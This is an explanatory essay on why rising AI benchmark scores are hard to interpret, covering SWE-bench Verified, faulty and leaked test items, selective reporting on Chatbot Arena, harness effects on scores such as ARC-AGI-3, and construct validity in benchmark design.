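# Why progress on AI benchmarks is hard to interpret

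## What people infer from a rising benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems or track them over time. As in a standardised test for people, every system gets the same questions and is marked by the same rule. The result is a number that anyone can plot on a chart.

Results on single benchmarks have changed what people believed about AI in general, and the course of the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts two cases. In 1987, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's first speech-to-text benchmark showed that the best AI methods of the day could not beat simple statistical ones, which helped cause a long period of low interest and funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other algorithms on ImageNet, an image classification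 benchmark, and interest returned.

An item is one task or question in a benchmark. The AI company Anthropic calls this a "task" and defines it as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at an item is a trial, and the logic that marks the attempt is a grader. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often run several trials per item. The score summarizes the marks, usually as the percentage of items passed.

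The target is what someone wants to know about or improve, such as useful software work or safe behaviour. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe how LinkedIn times its users on puzzle games such as sudoku and tells some of them that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. Speed at these games is the proxy and intelligence is the target. Benchmark scores are nearly always proxies too, because hardly anyone cares about the particular test items themselves.

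### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, tests whether an AI system can repair real software. AI developers soon began routinely reporting their scores on it when they released new models. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, users can file an issue, typically a bug report or feature request. To resolve the issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits to the code, and the project's maintainers merge the edits if they accept them.

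In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into a test. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept only the 2,294 pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing.

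For each item, the model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. The issue averages about 195 words, and the repository averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The model must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. The human fixes changed only about 33 lines on average, so a good part of the job is finding where to make the change.

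The testers apply the patch and run two groups of tests that the model doesn't see. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and pass only if the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group passed on the old code and must still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The item counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so a partial fix gets no credit.

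SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original items for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers checking each item. OpenAI discarded every item that any of the three had flagged as seriously defective and drew 500 from the rest. The developers estimated that an engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

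One of the items comes from SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A user reported that its kernS function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and pasted in the error message. The hidden test calls kernS on that expression and checks that it returns the right result. This item is about as well specified as an item can be, because the user described the exact fault that the test checks for.

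A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run code. This software is called the harness, and it includes the prompts, tools, memory and limits the model has during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the research group's own harness. The model gets a fairly simple prompt, a command line, two tools for editing files and a generous budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It works in a container with no network access, and Epoch AI removes the repository's later history so the model can't look up the human solution there.

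These details affect the score. When Epoch AI overhauled its harness, containers and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their results improved significantly. In the testing company Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* table, GPT 5.5 resolves 82.6% of the items in one harness and 76.4% and 76.2% in two others. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 items, OpenAI found that the older GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with the best one. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, so the SWE-bench website has a general leaderboard for whole systems and a separate view for comparing language models in a bare command-line harness.

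Scores on this benchmark have risen close to the maximum. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original items. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the Verified items in August 2024, and by February 2026 the best result was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026 Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%.

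Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by four items out of 500. The benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models for that reason. OpenAI had already stopped reporting its own scores in February, citing faulty tests and leaked solutions.

The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original items and 33.2% on the Verified ones, so some of the rise between Claude 2 and GPT-4o came from the change of items.

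### Six premises between the score and the goal

Most people who quote these figures use them to judge something broader than performance on 12 Python projects. OpenAI writes that the industry used the benchmark to measure how well models do software engineering on their own. The company also used it as one of the measures in its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities. A bolder reader might conclude from the same line that AI systems now do far more useful software work than they did two years ago, and that they will soon do nearly all of it. That conclusion requires six premises.

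1. The score truly records performance on the items. When the table has an item down as resolved, the model worked out a fix for the issue, and when the item is down as failed, it did not.
2. That performance reflects the named ability. Here the ability is software engineering, and the evidence for it is 500 repairs to Python code.
3. Equal gains in score are equal gains in ability. Going from 30% to 40% is as much of an improvement as going from 80% to 90%.
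4. The link between score and ability survives optimisation. Developers want a high score and select for it, and the score goes on tracking the ability while they do.
5. Gains in the ability move the target. If models get better at software engineering, more useful software work gets done.
6. The trend will continue. Whatever has pushed the line up so far will go on pushing at a similar rate.

The inferences people draw from a rising benchmark score can fail separately. A test can be marked correctly and still measure the wrong ability, and even a real gain in the right ability may not improve the target outcome if something else limits it.

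Not every claim needs all six, though. In the theory of testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* treats it as a property of that interpretation, not of the test alone. So whether SWE-bench Verified is a good benchmark depends on the claim it is used to support.

| Claim | Example | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
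| A milestone is passed | "A system can now resolve nine in ten of these issues" | 1 |
| A ranks above B | "A is the better software engineer" | 1 and 2, plus 4 if developers have optimised for the benchmark |
| Progress sped up | "Models improved faster this year than last" | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| We are halfway there | "At 50%, half the road to automated software work is behind us" | 1 to 5 |
| The goal arrives by a given date | "On this trend, AI does most software work by 2028" | 1 to 6 |

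The milestone claim requires so few premises because it is about the benchmark items themselves. Restating it as a claim about an ability, such as "AI can now do software engineering", also requires the second premise and usually the fourth.

A ranking depends only on order, so it doesn't need the premise about equal gains. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score is some reason to think one model better than another, but that questions about speed or acceleration require a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability. A ranking does need some assurance about optimisation, because the developer of A may have worked harder on this test than the developer of B.

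The claim that AI is halfway to a goal also assumes that scoring 100% on the benchmark would mean reaching the goal. The best systems now score 97% on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who reads it this way has to conclude that the automation of software work is almost complete.

Another essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes nearly the same distinction. It says ordinary benchmark scores are useful for ranking models loosely and tracking milestones, but very unreliable for judging whether progress has slowed, whether models are more than halfway to superhuman coding, or what level they will reach by the end of the year.

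### Real but weakly informative

Even if the marking is sound and models really do pass more items than before, the higher score may be very weak evidence about the target. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the target has improved, for instance that AI systems now get more useful software work done. Suppose also that the benchmark score has a 95% chance of rising if the target improved and an 80% chance if it did not, because in this imagined field nearly every new model beats the last one on the benchmark whether or not the target improves. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the score rise are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.19 to 1, so the probability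 that the target has improved goes from 50% to 54%.

In a field test, some firms get the new model, others keep the old one, and researchers count the working software each group delivers. Suppose the probability of a positive result is 0.6 if the target improved and 0.1 if it did not. The ratio is 6, so a positive result raises the same even chance of improvement to 86%. The field test is less sensitive than the benchmark, missing four in ten real improvements rather than one in twenty, but a positive result is much better evidence because it seldom occurs when the target has not improved.

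All four probabilities are invented for the example, and nobody knows the exact values for a real benchmark. But researchers can look for observations that would be surprising if the target had not changed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, partly does this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers of three of the original projects whether they would merge patches that had passed the hidden tests, and they would have rejected roughly half.

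Even when a rising score is weak evidence that the target improved, a score that fails to rise can be stronger evidence that it did not. On the invented figures, the probability of no rise would be 0.05 if the target improved and 0.20 if it did not, so seeing no rise would lower an even chance of improvement to 20%.

Adding more benchmarks that all rise together doesn't help much either. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three data points, since most of them are far from independent. If each rise has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, three independent rises would raise a 50% probability to 63%, while twenty would raise it to 97%.

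## When scores rise because the test is leaked, broken or gamed

The first premise, that the score accurately records performance on the items, can fail in four ways. An item can be faulty, so the grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. A model may have seen the answers in training. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. And people may compare two scores even though the harness or the set of items changed between them.

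For most claims, it matters a lot whether a fault affects every model equally. An error in the answer key lowers the score of every model that answers that question correctly, so the ranking can still be right even when all the scores are wrong. A leaked answer helps only the models that trained on it, so it can change the ranking.

### Faulty items

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the items. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 items (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Another team rechecked every issue the engineers flagged.

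OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 items had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model. In 35.5% of the items, the tests accept only one implementation. In a typical example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One SymPy item comes from a pull request that fixed three issues. The model is given the text of only one, but the tests cover all three. The developers who cleaned up the benchmark in 2024 had missed these flaws.

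The 59.4% figure covers only the items OpenAI picked, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose items that its model kept failing, which were likelier than average to be flawed. The 82 flawed items make up 16.4% of the full 500. This selection also made OpenAI unlikely to find the opposite fault, a test so weak that a wrong patch passes, because models don't keep failing items like that.

Items that nobody can pass lower the maximum score. If all 82 were truly impossible, a perfect model would get 83.6%, and a steadily improving model would seem to slow down as it approached that figure. On a chart, this defect in the test would look like a plateau in AI ability.

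Errors also held scores down on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, a typical one of which takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer and gets one point or none. If the problem or the stored answer contains an error, the model can reason correctly and still get nothing. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set.

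Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact, which is consistent with a fault that affected all models in much the same way. But a chart that joins the old scores to the new ones would show a jump in June 2026 that had nothing to do with better models.

Faulty items can also raise scores. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too in July 2026 and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

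An automated filter flagged 286 items, and OpenAI had them checked in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and studied the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each item, classing 200 as broken. In the second, engineers classed 249 as broken, with five reviewing each item. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

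Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements. But the engineers also found tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. They named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put it at 4.1%. Some faulty items therefore lower a model's SWE-bench Pro score and others raise it. Because the engineers and agents disagreed about how many items belong in each group, adding a fixed correction can't give the true score.

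### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its items come from public repositories that many developers use to train their models.

OpenAI saw an early sign of the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed items that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter named edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it included the parameter in its solution.

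OpenAI then looked for leaks across the whole benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and human fix for each item and let it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some items. Gemini did so for one item from the ID alone, and Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word.

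This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the items, but much weaker evidence of how much the leak raised their scores. OpenAI did not report how many items leaked, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted might also have been able to work it out without having seen it.

Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% means it failed 15 items. Even if all 15 were flawed, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 items that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the fixes. It may also have guessed the hidden requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too harsh. But memory is a serious possibility, and a near-perfect score on a test with this many flawed items should make readers more suspicious than a score of 80% would.

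*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes an older study that gives some idea of how large the effect can be. On two earlier coding benchmarks, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% between the items that most resembled the models' training data and those that least resembled it. Some of that gap may arise because code that appears often on the internet tends to be easy.

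OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for retiring the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that contamination can make rivals look better, especially developers of open models. But OpenAI's evidence also implicates its own model, and Anthropic has reported similar problems. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a footnote about signs of memorisation on three versions of SWE-bench. OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 has a footnote about memorisation beside the SWE-bench Pro score.

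### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer can also get a higher score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into a rating for each AI model, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often voters would prefer one model to the other. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

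Arena let developers test unreleased models privately. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 variants this way between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten. Neither company had to publish the results of the variants it dropped.

Every rating depends on a limited number of votes and so includes some luck, which makes the highest of several ratings too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B to see how much luck could matter. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

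LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their ratings are consistent with equal quality. That's true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher rating still gets a better rank from a 17-point difference that can only be noise.

LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. In one place the paper describes a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from twenty. LMArena says the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. It estimates that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also promised that when a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, it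 will mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes come in.

Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but a developer that can choose the variant Arena's voters like best out of 27 still has a real advantage. LMArena considers this a good thing, because the site helps developers find their best model. But it makes the comparison unfair to a developer that submitted only one version. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena didn't address this point in its first reply, and added that the unpublished scores would have helped people see how well each company was really doing.

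Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared less than a third. They also trained models on different mixtures of data, and raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain on Arena itself could be quite different. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a higher Arena rating means a better model in general.

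Rerunning a test can have a similar effect to testing more variants. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and found five changed figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Not every edit favoured OpenAI, but if a developer can choose which run to report, noise of that size is enough to change which model ranks first.

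### One model in two harnesses

Astra also got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. It published both on the same day.

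The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

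Astra's two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran every setting in both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

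With reasoning effort set to none, Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Both figures are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Some outlets, including The Next Web by its own admission, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, but the mixed comparison adds another 37 points that come mostly from the software around the model. Better software can also raise an older model's score. According to The Next Web, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

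Some models gain more than others from a better harness, which makes their scores hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI in which switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified moved scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. On GPQA-Diamond, another widely used test, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others, because of faults such as cut-off responses and wrongly transmitted settings.

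Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different sets of items. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items because of infrastructure problems. Those scores are not quite comparable with scores on all 500, particularly if the missing items are harder than average.

### When rankings survive

The best counterargument to these concerns comes from image classification. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too, even though researchers had competed on the old images for years.

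The computer scientist Moritz Hardt draws a general argument from such results in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay connected with his book on the subject. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise keeping a test set locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned their models against them for years, which by the standard theory should have ruined the results.

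Hardt points out that model rankings carry over well from one dataset to another. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in every other way. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracies don't carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

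His argument depends on training the competing designs on the same data, which researchers could do in the ImageNet era. A language model trains on whatever its developer has collected from the internet, and the people who test it don't know what that included. One model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares this to a weak student who crammed for the exam and a better student who prepared less, where the exam may well rank the weaker student higher.

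His proposed remedy is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) observe that language model benchmarks often contradict one another, even when they aim to measure similar skills. They train each model further on the same data for a benchmark before testing it, and report that this makes the rankings agree more. However, the method compares what models can do after this extra training, and a customer who uses a model as it comes may care more about how it performs without it.

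Hardt describes two more problems with rankings. Many language model benchmarks combine a large number of tasks into one ranking, much as an election combines votes. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models, even though the top models themselves are the same. Also, too few people can mark the work of very capable models, so researchers use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own answers. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, Hardt writes, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers marked by humans.

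Evidence from language models is more mixed than the ImageNet record. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match a popular test of grade-school arithmetic. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost very little. So contamination had raised some models' scores more than others', and a ranking based on the old problems would have placed those models too high. Rankings held up better after the FrontierMath correction of 2026, but it was a poor test for leaks because it mostly repaired existing problems, and a model that had already seen a problem would have kept that advantage.

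These faults most weaken claims about absolute performance. The claim that a system can resolve nine in ten SWE-bench Verified issues is doubtful when about one in six may be nearly impossible to pass without inside knowledge. Rankings are more reliable if the models ran under the same conditions and the gap is too large for leaks or luck to explain. Astra's 55-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the same ARC-AGI-3 harness is probably reliable, but a lead of a few items on SWE-bench Verified is not.

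## Whether a test measures the ability it is named for

Even if a benchmark has no faulty items or leaked answers, and its score accurately records how each model did, the score may be poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is named for. Using SWE-bench Verified to measure software engineering skill, for example, assumes that success at repairing Python code reflects that skill.

Psychologists have long worked on this problem because nobody can directly observe a trait such as anxiety or intelligence, which they call a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores support claims about the construct the test is named for.

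In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct, such as anxiety, gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour, as Freiesleben explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). A psychologist might expect anxious people to sleep badly and avoid risks. If people who score high on an anxiety test do neither, the test or the theory of anxiety is flawed.

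Samuel Messick's 1989 account of test validity concerns the inferences people draw from a score. A good mark on a French vocabulary test may be enough to place a student in a class, but not to hire her as an interpreter.

Several kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. Content validity requires the items to cover the important parts of the ability. SWE-bench Verified covers software engineering poorly because it leaves out designing systems, reviewing other engineers' code and working out what users want. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with tests of different abilities. If a coding benchmark ranked models in exactly the same order as a history quiz, it might be measuring how much the models had read.

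A test has predictive validity if its scores predict outcomes outside the test. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the hidden tests, which mainly shows that the scores overstate how much usable work the models produce. If models with higher scores also get more patches accepted, the benchmark still predicts which model is more useful.

### Why a test for people may fail for AI

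Lawyers in the United States usually have to pass a bar exam, which consists largely of written questions about the law. The exam doesn't test whether a candidate can keep track of a client's papers for months or notice that an important document is missing. It still predicts legal skill in people, because those who have been through law school and write good answers can usually do these things too, or can learn them quickly.

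A language model has read far more law than any human candidate, and its training may have given it the skills a law exam tests without the ones its designers assume candidates have. Those skills may go together in people but not in models, so someone has to check.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives an example from mathematics. AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This hardly matters for students, because anyone who can solve such problems can also multiply large numbers. But language models struggled with larger numbers, so a good AIME score didn't predict how well they would do on similar problems with harder arithmetic.

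The mismatch can also make a model look less capable than it is. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured format, which can be difficult for models. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses the point, so the score partly measures formatting.

### The argument against "general" benchmarks

Content validity is especially hard to establish when a benchmark is supposed to measure general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues, argues this using ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, as its main examples. Researchers had treated both as milestones on the way to general visual or language ability.

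Raji and colleagues argue that every dataset is finite and reflects the purposes and circumstances of the people who made it. A benchmark of general language understanding would need a representative sample of everything language understanding involves, but nobody has a list to sample from. Researchers have instead collected tasks that were available or that interested them. A higher score is evidence of progress on those tasks, but calling it progress in general language understanding needs further justification. Raji and colleagues recommend that researchers stop claiming generality and build tests with a narrower, clearly stated scope.

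The argument that a benchmark's tasks are unrepresentative is stronger against treating a high score as proof of general ability than against using the benchmark as a rough indicator. Unrepresentative tasks can still be informative if models that do well on them also do well on most other tasks.

### How 445 benchmarks support their claims

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark developers offer evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

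One expert coded each paper using a questionnaire about the ability under test, the task, the scoring and the developers' claims. In GSM8K, for instance, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one.

| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
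| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions that developers did give, 47.8% were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers, so two benchmarks of it may disagree without either containing a mistake. Few developers chose test items at random, and in 12.3% of cases they drew items only from datasets that were easy to get. A developer who takes whatever items are at hand has little basis for generalising from them to the whole ability.

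These percentages are approximate. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Readers of the 46.6% of papers that offer no evidence of validity have to take the connection between the score and the ability largely on trust, though the benchmarks may still be good.

### Formal tests of validity

Freiesleben proposes that researchers return to Cronbach and Meehl's approach and draw up a network of predicted correlations before they write a benchmark. Psychologists already have such a network for human reasoning in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory are above them, and a general factor at the top accounts for the correlations between the capabilities.

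A researcher who adopts this theory first writes and checks tests of the narrow tasks. A measure of reasoning should then combine several of these tests, including sequences, logical deductions and planning problems. Its scores should correlate with measures of memory and other capabilities roughly as the theory predicts. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can give the same model many more tests than a human volunteer would sit through.

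The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate differently to other capabilities in language models. He would still start from the human network, because people who hear that a model can reason will expect what they would expect of a person. If the predicted correlations don't appear, researchers can't immediately tell whether the benchmark is bad or the models' abilities are organised differently. Either way, they have learned that the word "reasoning" will mislead people about these models.

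Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes a statistical approach. Psychologists use latent factor models, which treat test scores as the product of a few hidden abilities plus error. When researchers apply these to AI, they leave out the size of each language model, which strongly affects its performance. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which relate performance to size, but their method of extracting capabilities from benchmark scores ignores measurement error. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. In simplified form:

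capability = a + b × log(model size) + remainder

score = c + d × capability + error

In the first line, a larger model tends to have more of an ability, and the remainder is how far a particular model falls above or below others of its size. In the second, the score is an imperfect indicator of that ability. Kearns fitted this statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to better than the scaling-law method did.

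Predicting unseen scores is a real test, and most claims about what a benchmark measures are never put to one. But the unseen scores also came from benchmarks, so the result can't establish that the estimated abilities predict useful work. The method also requires each model's size, which the leading companies often keep secret.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers need the result for every item, because an overall score leaves out too much. Exam developers routinely try out each question first, calculating how many test-takers get it right and whether those people also do well on the rest of the exam. If weak candidates pass a question more often than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong or the question may test something irrelevant.

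The same check could find many of the broken and leaked items that OpenAI had to look for by hand. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public collection of item-level results, to make the check possible. They also recommend factor analysis, which suggests whether the items measure one thing or several. However, a test can consistently measure one thing and still have the wrong name. If every item in a "reasoning" benchmark comes with long, confusing instructions, scores on the items may correlate because they all measure the ability to follow instructions.

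### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated, as though one general factor drove all the scores. If so, the choice of tasks matters much less than Raji and colleagues suggest. Even an arbitrary collection of tasks would predict performance on other tasks fairly well, and a misnamed benchmark would at least measure a model's overall capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, relies on this pattern.

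Epoch AI examined the pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). It used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models, then looks for further combinations in what remains. The largest component reflected general capability, with better models scoring higher on nearly every benchmark. A smaller one distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively strong at tasks that require using tools over many steps and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The general component doesn't capture these differences, which matter a great deal to a customer who needs a model for one kind of work.

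Finding a common factor also doesn't show what causes it. Suppose a model's mathematics score is its size plus a talent for mathematics, and its law score is its size plus a talent for law. The two talents are unrelated to each other and to size, and the variance of size is four times that of either talent. The correlation between the two scores is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, across all models, but zero among models of the same size. A factor analysis of all the models would find a strong general factor, even though being good at mathematics doesn't improve a model's law score.

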